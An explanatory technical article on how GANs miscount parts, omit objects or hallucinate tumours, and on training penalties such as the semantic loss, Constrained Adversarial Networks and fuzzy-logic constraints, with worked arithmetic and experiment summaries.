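Early image GANs made obvious errors in how they combined parts. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* shows pictures from GANs trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, at a resolution of 128 by 128 pixels. Some of the animals have the wrong number of body parts. Other objects look too flat, as if drawn without perspective. One picture, called "Fallout Cow", shows an animal standing on two legs and on four at the same time. The fur and background in such pictures can look right even when the parts do not fit together.

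According to the tutorial, these defects became noticeable only after researchers had reduced mode collapse by letting the discriminator compare each image with others in its batch. The tutorial predicted that better network designs would solve many of them. Its pictures show what GANs produced in 2016, but it does not report how many images were wrong.

Rege and Monteleoni (2019), in *Evaluating the distribution learning capabilities of GANs*, tested counting directly. They made 5,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with exactly three squares of the same size and orientation. Only the squares' positions varied, and they never overlapped, so all three were visible in every image. In photographs, by contrast, one of a cat's legs may be hidden behind another, so a GAN could reasonably learn that some cats have three legs.

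Rege and Monteleoni trained two GANs, one of them a Wasserstein GAN, for up to 150,000 steps. Both generated images with zero to five squares. The squares themselves were fine, with edges parallel to the sides of the image as in the training data. When the training images contained one square, most of the outputs also had one. They then continued training the GAN that had learned to draw a single square on images with three, but this didn't noticeably help.

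A likely reason is that a discriminator can recognise a well-formed square from a small patch of the image but needs the whole image to count three squares. There are also tens of millions of ways to place three squares in an image of this size, and the GANs were trained on at most 5,000 of them. A useful generator has to produce new arrangements without changing the number of squares, but the training examples don't show which kind of novelty is allowed. Rege and Monteleoni similarly note that, in images of faces, people call an unfamiliar hairstyle generalisation if it looks natural and poor learning if it does not.

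The experiment used small networks, and Rege and Monteleoni judged the images by eye without giving violation rates. It shows that two GANs of that period failed to learn a simple count from clean data, but not whether larger GANs would do better.

They also trained GANs on separate clusters of points in a plane. The generators placed some points in the empty space between clusters, as one would expect of continuous functions.

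### Objects that never appear

A GAN can leave out a difficult object instead of drawing it badly. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured this by running 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones through a segmentation network, which assigns each pixel to one of 336 classes such as "bed" or "person". They then compared the area each class covered in the two sets. A GAN that generated pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences.

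The averages alone can't show whether the generator drew people badly or left them out, because the segmentation network might fail to recognise a badly drawn person. Bau and colleagues therefore took real photographs containing people and searched for the closest image the generator could produce to each one.

Searching the whole generator for a way to reproduce a given photograph proved too difficult, so researchers searched only its later layers, starting from an internal state close to one that the early layers can produce. The later layers alone can make any image that the whole generator can, so if they can't reproduce a person who appears in the photograph, the whole generator can't either. When tested on images that the GAN had generated, the search reconstructed them almost perfectly.

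In reconstructions of the real photographs, large human figures disappeared. The scene looked as if nobody had been standing there, with no blur or distortion in the person's place. Average image quality stayed high because the generator omitted the parts that were hard to generate.

No rule about single images would catch this, because a church can have nobody outside it. The error exists only in the distribution of generated images. When a set of generated faces leaves out a group of people, the omission becomes a question of fairness.

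Researchers have disagreed about why GANs leave things out. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) lists two likely contributors. One is the discriminator's limited size, as in the theorem of Arora and colleagues. The other is the use of objectives related to the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the generator's outputs rather than the real data. This divergence penalizes the generator heavily for producing something implausible but only mildly for failing to produce something common, so the penalty for leaving people out is smaller than the penalty for drawing them badly.

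Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* argues that the choice of divergence does not explain why GANs lose variety, since the loss also occurs in GANs that approximate the opposite KL divergence, which heavily penalises omissions. The tutorial suggests that the order of training may be responsible. The generator should in theory be trained against the best possible discriminator, but because the two networks are trained in turns, it may instead be trained against the current one. The generator then does best by producing whichever single output that discriminator scores highest. This explanation fits the tutorial's observation that GANs often collapse further than their divergence would favour.

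Later GANs left out fewer objects. Bau and colleagues compared three of them on bedroom images. A Wasserstein GAN from 2017 generated too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN, published at the end of 2018, matched the real frequencies of those objects but still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

### Tumours added and removed

In medical imaging, a missing or invented object can change a diagnosis. Hospitals use several kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan, including two common ones called Flair and T1, which show the same tissue with different contrast. A GAN that translates Flair scans into T1 scans could spare a patient a second scan, but only if every tumour in the Flair image also appears in the T1 image.

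CycleGAN learns to translate without matched pairs of images. It needs only a collection of Flair scans and a collection of T1 scans, which may come from different patients. Let $F$ be the generator that turns a Flair scan $a$ into a T1 scan, $B$ the generator that translates back, and $D$ the discriminator for T1 scans. Training adjusts $F$ to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\big[-\log D(F(a)) + \lVert B(F(a)) - a \rVert\big]$$

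The first term is small when the translated scan looks like a real T1 scan. The second, the cycle-consistency term, is small when the original scan can be recovered from the translation. Neither term measures whether a tumour in $a$ is visible in $F(a)$.

Suppose half the Flair scans show a tumour but all the T1 scans in the training data come from healthy people. The discriminator then learns that a T1 scan with a tumour must be fake. An accurate translator would produce tumours in half its outputs, so its outputs would have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.216 from the T1 collection, by the same formula as for a table with 50% impossible rows. If the translator removed every tumour but was otherwise accurate, the divergence would be zero. Training on the adversarial term therefore favours removing the tumours.

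The cycle-consistency term doesn't always prevent this, because it only requires $B$ to restore the original image. $F$ can encode the tumour as a pattern in the pixels that is too faint for a doctor to notice but strong enough for $B$ to decode. The review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), which covers cancer imaging, describes evidence that CycleGAN learned to hide features of the original image in this way.

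Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested what happens when the share of tumours in the T1 collection changes. They used 1,700 slices from a public set of simulated brain scans, half with a tumour and half without, and kept 300 of them for testing. They trained three kinds of translator:

- **CycleGAN**, with unmatched scans. Half the Flair scans always showed a tumour, while the share among the T1 scans varied.
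- **A conditional GAN** like pix2pix, with matched scans of the same slice. Its discriminator sees the original along with the translation.
- **A network without a discriminator**, also with matched scans, which only minimises the average difference between each pixel and its true value.

Cohen and colleagues trained 33 models, three kinds at each of 11 shares of tumour scans in the training data, from 0% to 100%. They then used a separate classifier to detect tumours in the translated test scans. The test scans were the same for every model, so faithful models would all produce the same share of scans with tumours.

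As the share of training scans with tumours rose, the classifier labelled more of CycleGAN's output scans as having a tumour. When no training scans had tumours, CycleGAN removed tumours from sick patients' scans, and when all of them did, it added tumours to healthy patients' scans. The conditional GAN's results were more stable, but its pixel errors still varied with the training data. The network without a discriminator was the most consistent. Its main failure was that it couldn't translate tumours when trained only on scans without them. When every training scan had a tumour, it could still translate healthy scans, probably because a brain with a tumour also contains healthy tissue.

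The classifier was right only about 80% of the time, so its counts are rough, but the example images support the same conclusion. In some of them, the tumour shrinks or grows with the share of tumour images in the training set, even though the classifier still labels the image correctly. Cohen and colleagues call their introductory example a caricature because they chose training sets with either no tumours or only tumours. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often hospitals would encounter it. A milder mismatch could arise if, for instance, the Flair scans came from a cancer clinic and the T1 scans from the general population.

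Here, unlike in the tables, a generator without a discriminator did clearly better. The results differ because translation has a correct answer for each input. A pixel-by-pixel comparison with the true scan uses that answer, while CycleGAN's adversarial term compares only the two collections. Matched scans also matter, since the conditional GAN had a discriminator and was still steadier than CycleGAN. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* likewise describes pix2pix as more stable than CycleGAN but not free of likely hallucinations. It suggests marking the tumours in the training scans and adding a reconstruction term for those areas.

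Cohen and colleagues recommend that doctors not make diagnoses from translated images unless there is a way to verify the translation. They do not object to using such images as extra training data for other models.

### What the Fréchet inception distance misses

Researchers usually compare image generators by a single score, and the most common one is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, they run a set of real images and a set of generated images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. They take a list of numbers, called features, from one of its last layers. They then compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for each set. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated, the score is

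$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first part measures how far apart the averages are. The second measures how differently the features vary, where Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

Rare errors hardly affect FID. Suppose invalid images differ from valid ones only by one standard deviation in a single feature. If that standard deviation is 1, a generator with 10% invalid images has an FID of about 0.012, and one with 1% has an FID of about 0.00012. The tenfold drop in violations reduces FID almost a hundredfold, but reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence only about tenfold. If the features don't capture the error, for example because Inception can recognise a dog without counting its legs, FID doesn't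 change however common the error is.

FID also ignores the input to a translator. If a GAN removes the tumours from ten patients' scans and adds identical ones to the scans of ten healthy patients, the set can have the same mean and covariance as before. Its FID can then be perfect even though 20 scans are now wrong. If the reference set contains only healthy scans, removing tumours improves the FID, for the same reason that the discriminator gives tumour-free scans higher scores.

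FID does respond to omissions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) describes a test with generated images of handwritten digits, 1,000 for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers replaced a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with extra zeros, and FID rose as variety fell. Two other common scores, precision and recall, barely changed until the other digits had disappeared. Precision measures whether generated images lie in the region that real images occupy, and recall measures whether real images lie in the region that generated images occupy. A few remaining sevens were enough for sevens to count as covered in the recall score.

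But a rise in FID doesn't show what is missing from the images. Bau and colleagues applied the same formula to the areas covered by beds, people and other objects instead of Inception's features, and called the result the Fréchet segmentation distance. For the bedroom pictures, it was 428.4 for the Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN (an intermediate design) and 22.6 for StyleGAN. When a score is high, readers can check which objects cover too little or too much of the image. Because the distance measures area rather than number, a thin fifth leg on a horse would barely change it.

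## How can a logical rule become a training penalty?

The generators in these experiments learned only from examples, but training can also use a rule if a developer can write it as a logical formula. Di Liello and colleagues call a GAN trained this way a Constrained Adversarial Network (CAN). The generator's loss includes a penalty that grows with the probability that its output breaks the rule, so the generator gets a signal about violations even when the discriminator misses them.

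The method suits outputs made of discrete choices, such as the tiles of a game level. The generator gives a probability for each choice, for example 0.9 that a certain tile is part of a pipe. The penalty uses these probabilities because they vary smoothly, whereas a finished tile either is part of a pipe or isn't, with no gradient between the two.

### Why the ideal penalty is infinite

The derivation starts from the discriminator that multiplies its learned score $D(x)$ by a fixed validity test $v(x)$, equal to 1 or 0. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

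$$\log[D(x)\,v(x)] = \log D(x) + \log v(x)$$

In the form of the value function that Di Liello and colleagues use here, the generator minimises the average of minus this logarithm over its own outputs, so the test adds a penalty of $-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[\log v(x)]$. A valid object contributes $-\log 1 = 0$, but an invalid one contributes $-\log 0$, which is infinite, so the average is infinite if the generator has any chance of producing an invalid object.

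An infinite penalty matches the goal of never breaking the rule, but training cannot use it. Generators with 1% and 99% invalid outputs have the same penalty, and an improvement from one to the other earns nothing. Di Liello and colleagues therefore take the average first and the logarithm second:

$$\mathrm{SL}(G) = -\log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[v(x)] = -\log P(\text{valid}) \;\le\; -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[\log v(x)]$$

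The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality and holds because the logarithm's curve bends downwards. The new penalty, the semantic loss, is a lower bound on the old one and is infinite only if every output is invalid. It equals 0.010 when 1% of outputs are invalid, 0.105 at 10%, 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. The CAN's full objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) + \lambda\,\mathrm{SL}(G)$$

where the developer chooses the weight $\lambda$.

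With clean data and an ideal discriminator, a small share of impossible outputs raises the generator's ordinary loss (twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence) by about 0.69 times that share. The semantic loss adds about $\lambda$ times the share. With a weight of $\lambda = 1$, the penalty for a rare violation is therefore about two and a half times what it would be without the semantic loss, which discourages violations more strongly but is far from prohibiting them.

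### The semantic loss of two tiles

Suppose the rule is that exactly one of two tiles is a pipe, and the generator gives the first tile a 0.9 probability of being a pipe and the second 0.2. For a given noise vector, the two choices are independent, so the probability of each combination is the product of the probabilities of its two choices.

| First tile | Second tile | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
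| pipe | pipe | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | broken |
| pipe | other | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | satisfied |
| other | pipe | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | satisfied |
| other | other | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | broken |

The rule holds with probability 0.74, so the semantic loss is −log 0.74, or 0.30. Its slope is −0.81 with respect to the first probability, 0.9, and +1.08 with respect to the second, 0.2. Training therefore raises the first and lowers the second, towards the valid combination that is already more likely. If both probabilities were 0.5, the loss would be 0.69 but both slopes would be zero, because the rule favours neither tile, and the choice between them would depend on the discriminator.

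The loss is calculated from the generator's probabilities, which can differ from its finished outputs. In the Mario experiments, the finished level takes the most probable tile at each position, according to the *Supplementary Material for Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* (Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues, 2020). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the finished pair is therefore always valid, even though the loss is 0.30. Conversely, if exactly one of ten tiles must be a pipe and each has a 0.1 probability of being one, the rule holds with probability 0.39. But the most probable choice at every position is "other", so the finished output has no pipe and is always invalid.

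Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced the semantic loss in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, originally for networks that predict labels, not GANs. They started from properties that such a penalty ought to have. For example, a stricter rule must never have a lower loss, and a prediction that satisfies the rule with certainty must have a loss of zero. They proved that only one function, up to a constant factor, has all the properties they listed. Two formulas with the same meaning get the same loss, which is not true of penalties based on graded truth values.

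The semantic loss can help a lot when a rule is hard to learn from examples. In one test, a network had to predict the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing, and the dataset had only 1,600 examples. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of predictions that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%. The share that were entirely correct rose from 5.6% to 28.5%, so more than half of the valid paths were still wrong. Accuracy on individual connections fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

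### From a formula to a circuit

Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. Two tiles with two options each have four combinations, and each additional tile doubles the number. A Mario level in these experiments has 14 rows of 28 tiles, so even if each tile could only be "pipe" or "other", a level would have about 10<sup>118</sup> combinations. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024) note in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* that the problem is #P-hard in general. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows a fast method that works for every formula.

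A formula as a person would write it usually can't be evaluated piece by piece. "Exactly one" is naturally written as two statements, that at least one tile is a pipe and that at least one is not. With the probabilities above, the first holds with probability 0.92 and the second with probability 0.82. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.754 instead of the correct 0.74, because the statements concern the same tiles and so are not independent.

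Knowledge compilation rewrites the formula as a circuit of AND and OR gates in which this kind of arithmetic is correct. Two properties make it so:

- The inputs of each AND gate share no variables, so their probabilities can be multiplied.
- The inputs of each OR gate can never be true together, so their probabilities can be added.

For the two tiles, the compiled formula is "(first and not second) or (second and not first)", and the circuit computes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A second pass, from the result back to the inputs, computes the gradients used in training. Both passes take time proportional to the circuit's size.

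The circuit can be small because it reuses intermediate results. To apply "exactly one" to a row of tiles, it only has to keep two running numbers: the probability of no pipe so far and the probability of exactly one so far. After the first two tiles, these are 0.08 and 0.74. If a third tile has a probability of 0.5, the probability of exactly one becomes 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.41. Each extra tile adds a few operations, whereas it would double the length of a list of combinations.

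Compilation doesn't always remove the difficulty, because the circuit can be exponentially large in the worst case. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the fact that practical rules tend to have repeated parts. Alternatively, a program can sample outputs from the probabilities and count how many are valid. But if only one output in a million is valid, a sample of a thousand will usually contain none, and the estimate doesn't show how to find one.

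The developer compiles the formula into a circuit once, before training. The circuit is used only to supply gradients for the generator's weights, so the developer can discard it after training. The trained generator needs only its weights and a noise vector. A CAN therefore generates as fast as an ordinary GAN, in under 40 milliseconds per Mario level. However, nothing checks the rule during generation, so whether the output follows it depends entirely on how well the network learned.

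### Can the penalty remove every violation?

Di Liello and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that, under the ideal assumptions, a CAN gives no probability to invalid objects, however badly the training data are corrupted. Just before the proposition, they let the weight on the semantic loss go to infinity, although the proposition doesn't mention the weight. They argue in the proof that an equilibrium of the whole objective must also minimise the semantic loss, which is zero only when every output is valid.

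That step fails when the weight is finite, because minimising a sum does not necessarily minimise each of its terms. If the hospital's table contains errors, the adversarial term rewards the generator for reproducing them while the semantic loss penalises it for doing so, and the optimum is a compromise between the two.

The size of the compromise can be calculated. Suppose 10% of the training data violate the rule and a share $e$ of the generator's outputs do. The cheapest way to reach any given share is to match the data within the valid group and within the invalid group, so only $e$ matters. Apart from the constant −log 4, the ideal generator minimises

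$$J(e) = 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(0.1, e) - \lambda\log(1-e)$$

where $\mathrm{JSD}(0.1, e)$ is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those chances of a violation. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\log\frac{e\,(1.9-e)}{(0.1+e)(1-e)} = -\frac{\lambda}{1-e}$$

The solutions below are arithmetic from this equation, not published measurements.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Invalid share at the ideal optimum |
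|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 7.0% |
| 1 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.75% |
| 5 | 0.04% |
| 10 | 0.0002% |

No finite weight brings the share to zero. As $e$ approaches zero, the left side of the equation falls without limit while the right side only approaches $-\lambda$, so the two sides are always equal at some positive share. For large weights that share is about $0.053\exp(-\lambda)$, and each increase of 1 in the weight divides it by about 2.7. Proposition 1 is therefore correct as a limit, and a moderate weight would come close to that limit if training were ideal.

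With clean data, the penalty doesn't change the ideal optimum, since a perfect copy of the data already has a semantic loss of zero. Any benefit must then come from the ways real training falls short of the ideal. The paper's experiments all concern this second kind of benefit. One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Di Liello and colleagues called the claim about corrupted data very interesting but noted that no experiment tested it. Another dismissed Proposition 1 and the corollary before it as trivial.

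### The pipes in Super Mario Bros.

A pipe in *Super Mario Bros.* has a top-left and a top-right tile, with one or more pairs of body tiles below. Di Liello and colleagues trained on seven maps that contain pipes. They slid a window 28 tiles wide along each map, which gave 1,404 training samples. The baseline was a Wasserstein GAN, and the CAN was the same network with the semantic loss added.

The formula covers a square of two by two tiles and is applied at every position in the level, or 351 times by a simple count, because a formula for every arrangement of pipes in a whole level would have been extremely large. Each tile in the square is one of the four pipe parts or "other". The formula requires, for example, that a top-left tile have a top-right tile beside it and a left body tile below it. These squares are enough to cover the structure of a pipe, but because neighbouring squares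 overlap, the resulting loss is exact only for each square and not for the whole level.

| | GAN | CAN |
|---|---|---|
| Valid levels | 47.6% (±8.3) | 83.2% (±4.8) |
| Pipe tiles per level | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Average difference between levels | 0.0115 | 0.0110 |
| Training time | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 2 min |

The violation rate fell from 52.4% to 16.8%, so about one level in six still contained a broken pipe. The levels were nearly as varied as before when compared in pairs. Training took about 70% longer.

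Some of the improvement could come from the CAN's levels having fewer pipes to get wrong, but a rough estimate suggests that this part is small. If each pipe tile carries the same independent risk of an error, cutting the baseline's pipe tiles from 7.8 to 6.4 would raise its validity from 47.6% to about 54%. The remaining 29 percentage points would come from better pipes. This estimate could be somewhat off because the published averages don't include the number of levels with no pipes at all.

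The 18% loss of pipe tiles was also partly a choice. Di Liello and colleagues set the weight to 0.2 because it was the highest value that kept at least 80% of the pipe tiles, compared with the ordinary GAN. A higher weight might have produced more valid levels with even fewer pipes. (The weight isn't comparable with those in the table of ideal optima, since a Wasserstein critic scores on a different scale.)

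### How a generator can satisfy the rule without making pipes

A two-by-two square of sky satisfies every part of the pipe formula, because each part has the form "if this tile is present, that one must be too" and is true whenever the first tile is absent. A generator can therefore reduce its semantic loss to zero by never drawing a pipe. Di Liello and colleagues saw this happen when they gave the semantic loss a large weight. They also saw mode collapse, with pipes always in the same places.

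The slopes of the loss help to explain why pipes vanish. Let $t$ be the probability of a top-left pipe tile and $b$ the probability of a body tile below it. The rule fails only if the top is present and the body is missing, so the loss is $-\log[1 - t(1-b)]$. If $t$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.4, the slope is 0.73 for $t$ and −0.37 for $b$, so the push to remove the top is twice as strong as the push to add the body. In general, lowering $t$ reduces the loss faster than raising $b$ whenever $t + b < 1$. This is true almost everywhere early in training, when the generator's outputs are still uncertain and pipe tiles make up only about 2% of a level.

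Di Liello and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary GAN for the first 5,000 of 12,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then introduced the penalty, raising its weight linearly from zero to 0.2. By then, the generator produces recognisable pipes with some confidence. If $t$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.6, the penalty pushes more than twice as hard to add the missing body as to remove the top. This calculation simplifies the problem to two tiles, but it is consistent with the reported success of the delay. The adversarial objective also helps, because a critic can easily recognise a set of levels without pipes as artificial.

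The same problem occurs outside GANs. In *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after removing the labels from all the sixes. They replaced those labels with the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. Earlier methods tended to satisfy this rule by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, so they learned nothing about sixes. Li and colleagues added variables that track which part of the rule each example satisfies, and the network reached 98.8% accuracy on sixes, close to the result with full labels. Takemura and Inoue (2026) work on the same digit problem in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. They tie each output of the network to a single logical statement, so that a violation sends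 its gradient directly to the output responsible.

### Does the semantic loss reduce variety?

A second shortcut is to settle on one valid solution and ignore the others. For the two tiles, the semantic loss is zero only when one tile has probability 1 and the other has probability 0. A generator that weights the two valid combinations equally has to give each tile a probability of 0.5, which makes half its outputs invalid.

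van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved that this is a general result. If a network gives independent probabilities, it can reach the minimum of the semantic loss only by being certain about some of its outputs, and those certain outputs must be enough to guarantee the rule. Their example is a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. A network with independent outputs has to decide that red is definitely off or that green is definitely off, even when it has no evidence for either.

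Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disagree about the cause. They ran the traffic-light task with pairs of handwritten zeros and ones, where a one meant that a light was on, and found no such bias. Their training set included pairs that broke the rule, labelled as violations. A network that always predicts that red is off would misclassify those pairs, so the shortcut gives it no advantage. In their view, van Krieken and colleagues had used a truncated loss that counts only the examples where the rule holds.

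A CAN has to use the truncated form because its generator should always satisfy the rule and never gets an example in which it should not. The remedy from the traffic-light experiment is therefore unavailable. But a GAN's outputs can also vary with its noise vector. The generator can map one noise vector to "pipe, other" with certainty and the next to "other, pipe", and the semantic loss is zero for both. The loss does not favor varied outputs over repeated ones, so the incentive for variety has to come from the discriminator.

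### Constraints with a switch

A developer may want some rules to apply only on request. Di Liello and colleagues give the generator an extra input $c_i$ for each optional rule $\psi_i$ and train it on the formula

$$(c_1 \leftrightarrow \psi_1) \wedge (c_2 \leftrightarrow \psi_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (c_k \leftrightarrow \psi_k)$$

The double arrow means "if and only if". After training, a user sets a switch to 1 to ask for outputs that satisfy the corresponding rule. The circuit isn't needed to generate these outputs either, because the generator has learned to respond to the switch.

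The double arrow also requires the generator to break the rule when the switch is off. Suppose the switch controls the rule for two tiles and the probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.2. With the switch at 1, the loss is 0.30. With the switch at 0, the loss is 1.35, because the probability of breaking the rule is only 0.26. For the rule to have no effect on the loss when the switch is off, a developer would need a one-way arrow, "if $c_i$ then $\psi_i$".

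The only experiment with switches used a GAN that designs small molecules and was also trained with rewards for useful chemical properties. Four switches controlled whether a molecule contained carbon, nitrogen, oxygen or fluorine. According to the supplement, each switch was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 during training. If the circuit treats such a value as a probability, a switch near 0.5 gives the generator almost no training signal, because the loss is about log 2 whether or not the atom is present.

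Di Liello and colleagues report that the switches slowed the loss of variety that the rewards usually cause, which allowed longer training. They don't report how often a molecule contained the requested atoms, which would test the switches directly. One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether there was any empirical evidence for switchable constraints and found the description too brief. Three of the four reviewers noticed that the share of valid molecules fell from 97.4% to 96.6%. The penalty in this experiment concerned the choice of atoms rather than chemical validity, so the drop is weak evidence of whether a semantic loss can enforce the rule it encodes.

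### Other objections, and later results

The reviewers also questioned how new the method was. The semantic loss came from Xu and colleagues, and one reviewer argued that a developer could already have added a rule to an energy-based GAN. The discriminator in such a GAN gives each output an "energy" that is low for realistic outputs, and a rule would add energy to invalid ones. The CAN differs in that it calculates the rule's probability exactly and allows the circuit to be discarded.

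Another objection was that training gives a biased estimate of the semantic loss. The circuit computes the exact probability for one noise vector, but the loss takes the logarithm of the average over all noise vectors, which training can only estimate from a batch. Taking the logarithm of that estimate introduces the bias. Suppose half of all noise vectors satisfy the rule with probability 0.5 and the other half with certainty. The true loss is −log 0.75, or 0.29, but batches of one noise vector would give 0.35 on average. Larger batches reduce the bias. The reviewer who raised this thought the authors' reply had left it unresolved, but still raised the paper's score to 7. A second reviewer raised theirs to 6.

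Later studies have found gains of very different sizes. *Logical GANs* (2025) uses another logical penalty and reports that 92% to 98% of structures satisfied their specifications in a simulation, but that improvements were only 5% to 14% when actual neural networks were trained. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested the semantic loss on prediction tasks and found that it changed the average F1 score by at most 0.02. The most constrained tasks benefited most, with gains of 0.11 to 0.15 on sudoku. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that the loss made a large difference for paths through a grid but hardly any for ordinary image classification with full labels.

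A fourth reviewer pointed out that a CAN guarantees nothing about any single output, which matters most when validity is hard to check. Checking one output against a logical formula is easy, even if weighted model counting is hard, because a program only has to read the tiles and evaluate the formula. Di Liello and colleagues advise that safety-critical applications always validate a CAN's outputs before use. The penalty means that fewer outputs fail this check. To obtain 100 levels with intact pipes, a developer would have to generate about 210 with the ordinary GAN and about 120 with the CAN.

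## What do graded truth values and physics penalties add?

The semantic loss needs a probability for each discrete choice, but many generators output continuous values, such as haemoglobin levels, coordinates or the velocity of a fluid. A developer can instead impose a soft constraint, either by giving each output a degree of truth between 0 and 1 or by penalising how far it departs from a physical law.

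### Truth between 0 and 1

Fuzzy logic allows a statement to have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), whereas ordinary logic allows only those two values. For the haemoglobin rule, a developer could pass the margin $m$ through the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which maps any number into that range. The possible row with a margin of 1.4 gets a truth value of 0.80, and the impossible row with a margin of −0.8 gets 0.31. The truth value changes smoothly with the two haemoglobin levels, so it supplies a gradient.

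The sigmoid has two side effects. A valid row for a patient with a single blood test has a margin of zero, so its truth value is only 0.5. Large errors also get little correction, because the sigmoid is almost flat far from zero. Its slope is 0.21 at a margin of −0.8 but only 0.007 at −5.

Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs) extend this idea to a whole logical language, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, set out in full. Objects are lists of numbers, and a variable stands for a batch of them. A predicate, such as "is on the grid", is a function that returns a truth value, and it is often a neural network. *logLTN* (2023) gives a typical set of formulas for combining truth values $a$ and $b$:

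$$\neg a = 1-a, \qquad a \wedge b = ab, \qquad a \vee b = a+b-ab$$

A program can apply these operators to a formula as written, without first compiling it into a circuit. Some other operators work poorly for training. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) points out that the "drastic product", a version of "and", has a slope of zero almost everywhere. If "and" is the minimum of its inputs, only the lowest input gets a gradient.

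### Turning "for all outputs" into a score

A rule usually applies to every output, so an LTN has to combine the truth values of a whole batch. Multiplying them is strict but impractical for large batches, since a thousand values of 0.99 have a product of about 0.00004. LTNs therefore usually take some kind of mean. *Logic Tensor Networks for Semantic Image Interpretation* (2017) justifies this with the example of a tailless cat, since a mean allows "every cat has a tail" to remain mostly true despite the exception. But in a GAN, the exceptions are the errors the developer wants to remove, so it matters how much weight the mean gives them.

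*Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) gives the usual formulas for truth values $u_1, \dots, u_n$:

$$\text{for all: } 1 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_i)^p\Big)^{1/p} \qquad\qquad \text{there exists: } \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The first formula is one minus the power mean of the errors, and the second is the power mean of the truth values. Suppose two outputs satisfy a rule completely and a third breaks it completely, so the truth values are 1, 1 and 0. With $p = 2$, "for all" scores 0.42 and "there exists" scores 0.82, while the ordinary mean is 0.67. A higher $p$ moves the "for all" score towards the lowest truth value and the "there exists" score towards the highest.

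The two formulas also focus training on different outputs. With truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the slope of the "for all" score is 0.57 for the bad output and 0.06 for each good one. With the power mean, the slopes are 0.05 and 0.41. Training with the power mean as the "for all" score would therefore mostly improve outputs that already satisfy the rule.

LTNs can also express rules about sequences. *sLTN* (Rinaldi and Serafini, 2026) adds a way to refer to time steps, so that a formula can require a property that holds at one step to hold at the next. In the paper's example, a handwritten digit in a video must stay complete once it is fully drawn. A hospital could use the same kind of formula to require that a lifelong diagnosis, once recorded, appear in all of a patient's later records.

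### One rule, two losses

Di Liello and colleagues considered using fuzzy logic in their CAN but objected that two formulas with the same meaning can produce different losses. They illustrated this with the rule that exactly one of two statements is true, using Łukasiewicz operators, which define "and" as $\max(0, a+b-1)$ and "or" as $\min(1, a+b)$.

A developer can write the rule as "at least one is true, and at least one is false" or as "only the first is true, or only the second is". The table applies both wordings to the two tiles from the semantic loss example, and to a pair with values of 0.5. It also shows the product operators from *logLTN*. All the figures follow from the definitions by arithmetic.

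| Operators | Wording | Values 0.9 and 0.2 | Values 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | At least one true, at least one false | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Łukasiewicz | Only the first, or only the second | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Product | At least one true, at least one false | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Product | Only the first, or only the second | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact probability, for independent choices | Either | 0.74 | 0.50 |

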